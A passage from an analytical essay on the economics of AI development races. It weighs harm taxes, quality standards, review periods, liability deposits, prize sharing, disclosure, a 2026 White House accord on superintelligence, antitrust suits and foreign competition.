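| **Minimum quality of 0.93** | Both 2.64 years | 0.93 | 0.71 |

The tax makes a poor model less profitable, so the first firm waits about five months longer to release. This closes 54 percent of the gap between the outcome with no rule and the best outcome, in both the corrected version and Qi's original. The tax can't close the rest because the first firm still gets the larger share of the market.

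A strict enough minimum standard removes the race. Once a model meets a standard of 0.93, neither firm would wait longer even without a rival, so both release as soon as the standard allows. If the firms could make a binding agreement to release together at 2.4 years, the benefit would be almost as high, at 0.70. In this example, then, the race for customers does far more damage than the firms' indifference to harm.

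A standard between the unregulated quality and the best one can leave society worse off than no rule. Qi concludes that any such standard is an improvement, but this doesn't hold once the second firm's response is taken into account. With a minimum of 0.46, the second firm would rather share the market at once than wait two years for 30 percent of it, so the standard delays the first release by under three months but brings the second forward by 21 months.

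The bigger problem is knowing what to measure. Qi treats quality and safety as the same thing, but a capable model that helps criminals would still meet a standard for capability. Safety standards are also slow to write, and Qi notes that the European Union has repeatedly missed its deadlines for the technical standards that its AI Act relies on. Qi adds that firms can release first in places without a standard.

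### Why a waiting period may not help

A government could make developers wait between submitting a model and releasing it. Qi argues that this backfires if developers can't change the model during the review. Each firm wants to release on the same date as before, so it submits earlier, when the model is worse. With a wait of about ten weeks, the first model would have a quality of 0.17 instead of 0.32. Qi compares this kind of review to drug approval, where a company can't reformulate a drug during the review, and to China's system of assessing AI services before they go public.

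Qi's equations don't support this conclusion. The wait postpones the profits of the first firm and the second firm equally, so the date at which a firm would rather release first than second doesn't change. Firms submit their models when they would otherwise have released them, and the same models reach the public later. In this model, the freeze makes the wait useless but not harmful. A six-month wait leaves the net benefit at 0.05, almost what it was with no rule.

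If developers may keep working during the wait, Qi expects a later release and a better model. But a firm could then submit an unfinished model early to start the waiting period. A three-month wait would change nothing, and a six-month wait would move the first release only from 4.6 months to six. To get the improvement Qi describes, the regulator would have to refuse models that aren't ready, which would again mean setting a minimum standard.

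A waiting period can still help if other people use the time. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access before release. Earlier drafts set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The purpose is to let defenders fix their systems, as in *The Oracle's Gambit*, so the wait can help even if the model doesn't change. But 30 days is much shorter than the 12 to 24 weeks that were best in that game, and giving access is voluntary.

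### Liability and a shared prize

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a developer deploys AGI because its rival would otherwise deploy it at the same risk. Harm taxes and standards don't address this problem, so David Tan proposes two remedies that change how much a developer gains by deploying first rather than second.

The first is a liability that only the developer that deploys would pay. In the earlier example, AGI costs $20 billion to deploy, has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and costs each developer $500 billion if it isn't. Racing developers want to go first once AGI is worth $25 billion. Counting both developers' losses, it is worth deploying only at $275 billion. With a liability of *K* billion dollars for an unsafe deployment, the racing threshold becomes

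(20 + 0.2*K*) / 0.8.

The liability reaches $275 billion, twice one developer's loss, when *K* is $1,000 billion. Neither the developer's own loss nor its rival's affects its choice between leading and following, so the liability has to cover both. It would have to be larger still to cover harm to everyone else.

Nobody could collect the money after a true catastrophe, so Tan wants developers to deposit it in advance and lose it if they deploy a system without an independent safety certificate. This works like the formula only if the certifier can tell which systems are unsafe. A deposit of $1,000 billion is also impossible, since even Anthropic has only $146.6 billion available. A deposit of $100 billion would raise the threshold from $25 billion to $50 billion.

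Tan's other remedy is to guarantee the second developer a share of the prize. If the share is *S*, the threshold in billions of dollars is 20 / (0.8 × (1 − 2*S*)). A share of 25 percent raises the threshold to $50 billion, and a share of about 45 percent to $275 billion. At 50 percent, developers have no reason to go first.

The effects of the two remedies multiply. The $100 billion deposit and the 25 percent share each double the threshold, so together they raise it fourfold, to $100 billion. This is the best reason to combine them, since neither a huge deposit nor an almost equal split is likely on its own.

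The share has its full effect only if it goes to the rival. Under a windfall clause as first proposed, a company promises to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. Giving away 45 percent in this way would make winning less attractive without making losing any better, so the threshold would rise only to about $45 billion. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds such a clause to the race between teams that Armstrong and colleagues modelled.

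In Gan's model, a smaller prize would also slow the race. If the prize were two thirds smaller, racing developers would cut their research share from 50 to 8 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 49 percent. The main objection to the sharing rule is that it might be unenforceable when it matters most, because a company whose AGI gave it overwhelming power might not honour a contract.

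### Showing rivals what a developer has

Fudenberg and Koh see a benefit in letting outside evaluators reveal developers' internal progress, because secrecy makes racing more attractive. In the earlier example with a hazard of 0.16 a year, developers can hold back together only if each learns of the other's progress within five months. Keeping models internal for ten months would rule out this restraint, unless an evaluator reported the progress after one month.

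Disclosure can also make a race worse. According to *Information Hazards in AI Races*, developers may compete less if they discover they are far apart, but may cut corners to win if they discover they are close. Armstrong and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge, but *Information Hazards in AI Races* finds that this holds only when the race is highly decisive, meaning a small advantage is enough to win.

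An evaluator could avoid some of this danger by reporting only whether a developer had exceeded an agreed limit. Rivals would learn enough to respond to cheating, but not how close the race was. This works only if developers have agreed on a limit, so disclosure is more useful alongside a common rule than instead of one.

### Publishing research findings at once

Developers could go further and share how their models work. Gan considers an ideal form of open source in which every developer publishes its capability findings immediately. No developer can then get ahead, so there is no contest. Because each developer's research advances all of them equally, each bears the full danger its research adds, in proportion to what it gains. Developers then choose the same slow pace as under a common rule, with an average research share of 0.06 percent.

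Publication slows research here because it removes the private reward for doing it. The slowdown is good if speed is dangerous, but if the danger is small, customers just wait longer for better models.

Delaying publication restores part of the contest. With Gan's baseline numbers, a developer three months ahead of two equal rivals has a 38 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with 33 percent if all three are level. For a prize of $300 billion, that lead is worth about $15 billion. Each developer would also like to read its rivals' findings while keeping its own best findings private, and unpublished research is hard to detect.

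Published findings also reach foreign developers and criminals. Sharing them only among domestic companies would avoid some of this, but findings known to several thousand employees at competing firms probably wouldn't stay secret for long. Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals, so we can't use it to judge whether the slower race at home would justify helping developers abroad.

Publishing safety findings is much easier to defend. It lowers the danger for every developer and gives rivals less help in building stronger models.

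### The White House accord

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September 2026, with the heads of five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and of the chip company Nvidia. Gan, quoting from its text, describes four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. An internal team checks that these controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator examines them, and an independent board committee oversees the results. The companies will also "meet regularly to establish standards".

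The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. The companies say they are "committed" to its steps and accept that governments might later make them law. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (Webindia123, 2026) describes the accord as "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

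None of the accord's terms limits how fast the companies develop, so in Gan's model each developer gains as much from speed as before and the race doesn't slow. The accord could still reduce danger if the audits led to more safety work. But developers would respond by speeding up, so even the 25 percent safety share discussed earlier, far more than the accord requires, would leave the chance of catastrophe at 54 percent. Making the four layers compulsory by law wouldn't change this.

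The other models point to similar gaps. An audit works like Qi's minimum standard only if a failed audit stops the release, and under the accord nobody outside the company can stop it. An audit helps developers hold back together only if rivals learn the results, and the companies don't have to publish them.

I think the accord is most valuable as a foundation for stronger rules. Tan's deposits need a certifier, and a common rule needs inspectors who can see what a company's chips are doing. If the auditors gain that access and the skill to use it, a later law could build on their work. The risk is that the companies and the government will treat the accord as a substitute for such a law.

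### Agreements to slow down and antitrust law

Antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to compete less, and an agreement to slow AI development could look like that. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' public support for slowing development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

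Economic theory gives some support to both sides. In the basic race described earlier, where AI poses no danger, two firms are worth $8.7 billion together if they cooperate and $6.5 billion if they compete, and cooperation delays the discovery by seven months. Developers would therefore like to slow down together even if AI were safe, so their support for a slowdown is poor evidence that it would benefit the public. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita made a similar point to UChicago Harris, saying that firms may support common rules because the rules relieve competitive pressure.

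But similar statements don't prove a deal either. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two developers can hold back without a deal because each expects the other to match its speed. Each might then announce that it would slow down if others did, simply because that was in its own interest.

Most of the antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust*, which the US Chamber of Commerce (2026) published in November, opposed a formal exemption for developers but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance without an exemption seems sensible to me for talks about testing methods or security. Gan notes that the Justice Department already judges qualifying research ventures and standard-setting by weighing their benefits against their harm to competition. The accord's regular meetings might qualify, although Gan cites the law firm Crowell & Moring's view that they could raise antitrust concerns.

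Guidance is less likely to be enough for a joint limit on research, which directly delays better products. Gan suggests distinguishing limits on research speed from agreements on prices or output, but adds that the model doesn't show that an exemption would be harmless. A limit set by law would avoid most of the problem, because developers wouldn't have to agree with each other. It would also let people other than the developers choose the limit. That matters because customers might prefer a faster pace than the companies do, and bystanders might prefer a slower one.

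### Incumbents and rivals abroad

Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention would mainly protect established companies and their profits. How far this is true depends on the details of the rule. Suppose Alder has four times as much compute as a newcomer. Without a rule, Alder uses half its compute for capability research and the newcomer uses 95 percent. With square-root returns, Alder's research is then 1.45 times as fast. If a rule makes both use the same share, Alder's research is twice as fast, and the newcomer loses its best way of catching up. A limit on the absolute amount of research compute would avoid this, because it could restrict Alder without affecting the newcomer. But it would also let more developers reach the frontier, which increases the danger in most of these models.

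A domestic rule also doesn't bind foreign developers. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan's common rule would delay the end of the dangerous period by 51 months, far longer than the rival would need to catch up. The version with a 12-month limit is closer to that time, but it leaves the chance of catastrophe at 47 percent.

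Developers could achieve much more with a year if they used it differently. That 47 percent applies if they keep only 5 percent of their compute on safety. In Gan's paper on risk ceilings, a developer instead spends the first year on safety research alone. Its compute quadruples in that time, so it can then do the original 18 months of capability research with an eighth of its compute instead of half. If the rest goes to safety, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8 percent, even if safety research is about 30 percent less productive than in the baseline.

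This plan would leave customers with no service for two and a half years. Gan estimates that they would lose 13 percent of the value they would otherwise have received over five years. A company with no sales would run out of money long before the two and a half years ended unless a government paid its bills. If safety research is as productive as in the baseline, a version of the plan that meets a risk ceiling of about 1 percent a month needs only 7.5 months of safety work at the start, and customers lose 4.1 percent of that value.

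The result depends heavily on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Without protection, the final model's monthly danger would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it almost six times. In the baseline, that takes at least 17 of the 30 available months, even if all compute goes to safety. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, no plan can satisfy both the ceiling and the 12-month limit, and the government would have to choose between accepting more danger and letting the foreign rival catch up.
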